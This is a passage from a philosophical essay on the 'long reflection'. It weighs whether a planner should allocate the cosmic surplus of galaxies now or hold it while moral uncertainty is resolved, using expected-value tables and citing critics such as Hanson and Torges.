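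An AI might simulate a wiser version of someone and report that she would come to care only about making a certain crystal. She doesn't care about the crystal now, and hearing the report won't change that. Torges argues that to care about it, she would have to go through the experiences that changed her simulated self, which takes time on the scale of a human life. Different ways of simulating a wiser self may also give different results, and he thinks there is no special reason to trust one over the others. Even if there are moral facts and the AI discovers them, people might find them abhorrent and ignore them.

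If Torges is right that some of these questions have no true answer, the planner's calculation needs a different interpretation. Her credence of 0.5 in hedonism might instead be the chance that she would value only pleasure after reflecting in a way she endorses. Waiting would then be better by her future self's standards, and she may wonder why those should count for more than her present ones.

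His argument makes little difference to how many galaxies would be lost. A century of reflection would lose about 300 of the 20 billion, and 10,000 years would lose about 30,000. The length of the reflection matters much more to whether anyone could keep the surplus unclaimed until it ended.

### Why the wait may not hold

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that humanity could put off irreversible changes while it reflects, according to the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. He argues that many small, local choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. A related criticism, recorded in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry, is that making itself safe enough to reflect would probably require humanity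 to settle questions about global government and space, which are among the questions it wanted to reflect on.

These objections are strongest against a plan to hold all of society still. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests narrower measures, such as a temporary ban on settling or acquiring space resources, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. People could still change in every other way. But somebody would have to enforce the ban, and enforcement could make the future less valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of the future by 5%. If holding the surplus required such a government, the loss would be as large as that from 250 million years of delay.

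A country that expects the ban to fail has a reason to move early. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines two ways such a country could keep rivals out. Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would raise rivals' costs of building a comparable presence by only about 5–7%. Satellites that destroy rockets as they launch would be a more serious barrier, and might cost $150–390 billion to set up against today's launch sites. But rivals could launch too many rockets to stop, attack the satellites or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues think there is about an 85% chance that an early lead in space would grow large but remain recoverable, and about a 5% chance that it would lead to complete domination.

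Their estimates concern access to space from Earth, but whoever controlled that access would also decide who sent the first probes to other galaxies. If waiting created all of that 5% risk, and the winner used the surplus for something worthless, our planner should still wait if the chance of learning the truth were above about 5.3%. Much of the risk would presumably exist even if she allocated the galaxies today, so the true threshold is probably lower.

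In a free-for-all, the loss could be larger. Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* describes settlers racing to claim as much as possible, perhaps using up whole stars to speed their probes. How much they would waste is unclear, but the race would favour groups that care only about acquiring more, and anyone who stopped to reflect would fall behind.

People could also lock in their values without claiming any territory. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that decisions about the rights of digital minds, a world government or the transfer of control to AI systems might become permanent this century. A dictator might even avoid learning what is good, in case it changed what he wanted.

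### When reflection pulls people apart

Even if the pause holds, people may not reach the same answer. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Advanced technology might lengthen the walk, since people could alter their own minds and consult AI advisers trained in different ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that past agreement is a good guide. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

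AI could still settle disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are poorly suited to it. If so, a planner might reasonably put the chance of learning the truth well above 10%. Disputes are most likely to persist between people who reason well from different starting points, as a hedonist and a perfectionist may.

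If the planner reflects and finds no answer, she loses very little, because she can still do what she would have done at the start, with slightly fewer galaxies. But if reflection makes her certain of the wrong answer, she could lose everything by giving the whole surplus to the wrong end. The danger is similar if one faction wins the argument by manipulation and takes control.

How well a split insures against this depends on how value grows with resources. If value is linear, a 50/30/20 split now has an expected value of 0.38. Reflecting and then following the verdict beats that split if the verdict is right more than 38% of the time, and beats putting everything into hedonium now if it is right more than half the time. If value grows with the square root of resources, the best split now has an expected value of 0.62, so she should split unless the verdict would be right at least 62% of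 the time. If the rivals to hedonism are satiable, setting aside small reserves for them and putting the rest into hedonium has an expected value of 0.99999, so she should allocate now if there is almost any chance of a confident mistake.

For a group, the timing of an agreement also matters, because people who are unsure of their ends today might accept shares that they would refuse once each had become certain of a different end. They could agree on who controls which galaxies before they start reflecting, and decide later how to use each share. Any who still disagreed after reflecting could trade.

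### Serving the satiable ends first

The planner can also allocate part of the surplus now and hold the rest. The obvious ends to start with are the satiable ones, because the two reserves that nearly fulfilled them in the earlier calculation took only 0.0026% of the surplus, about as much as would be lost by waiting 130,000 years.

Holding the rest makes sense only if there are rival linear ends to choose between. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.4 in a linear hedonism, 0.3 in a linear perfectionism and 0.3 in a satiable pluralism, with equal stakes. If she waits, there is some chance that the unallocated galaxies will go to something worthless under every theory. Otherwise she learns which theory is true. She has three options:

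| Chance of losing the held galaxies | Reserve for the pluralist, rest to hedonium now | Hold everything | Reserve for the pluralist now, hold the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Allocating a reserve now and holding the rest is better than holding everything unless the risk of loss is tiny, and better than allocating everything now until that risk reaches about 43%. It immediately secures nearly all the value possible under pluralism and leaves open the choice between the two linear ends.

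The same approach helps with concave ends that are harder to satisfy. With the original credences, square-root values and a 30% chance of losing whatever the planner holds, splitting everything now scores 0.62 and holding everything scores 0.70. Dividing a tenth of the surplus now in the best proportions and holding the rest scores 0.74. With linear ends, allocating a tenth now scores between the two extremes, so the planner should either hold or allocate the whole surplus.

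If the planner reserves 1% in case a satiable end needs more, she gives up the same amount as she would by delaying 50 million years. That loss is small compared with a plausible chance of losing the rest. She could reserve less at first and add to it later, but the additions would have to come from the galaxies that might be lost.

An early reserve is poorly suited to pluralist worlds that will contain suffering, because the planner might later accept a strict suffering-focused view and regret creating something she cannot undo. Keeping the reserve small does not solve this on views where one bad star can eliminate half of the achievable value. The planner could begin with worlds that are not wrong to create under any theory she takes seriously, and postpone the others along with the rest of the surplus.
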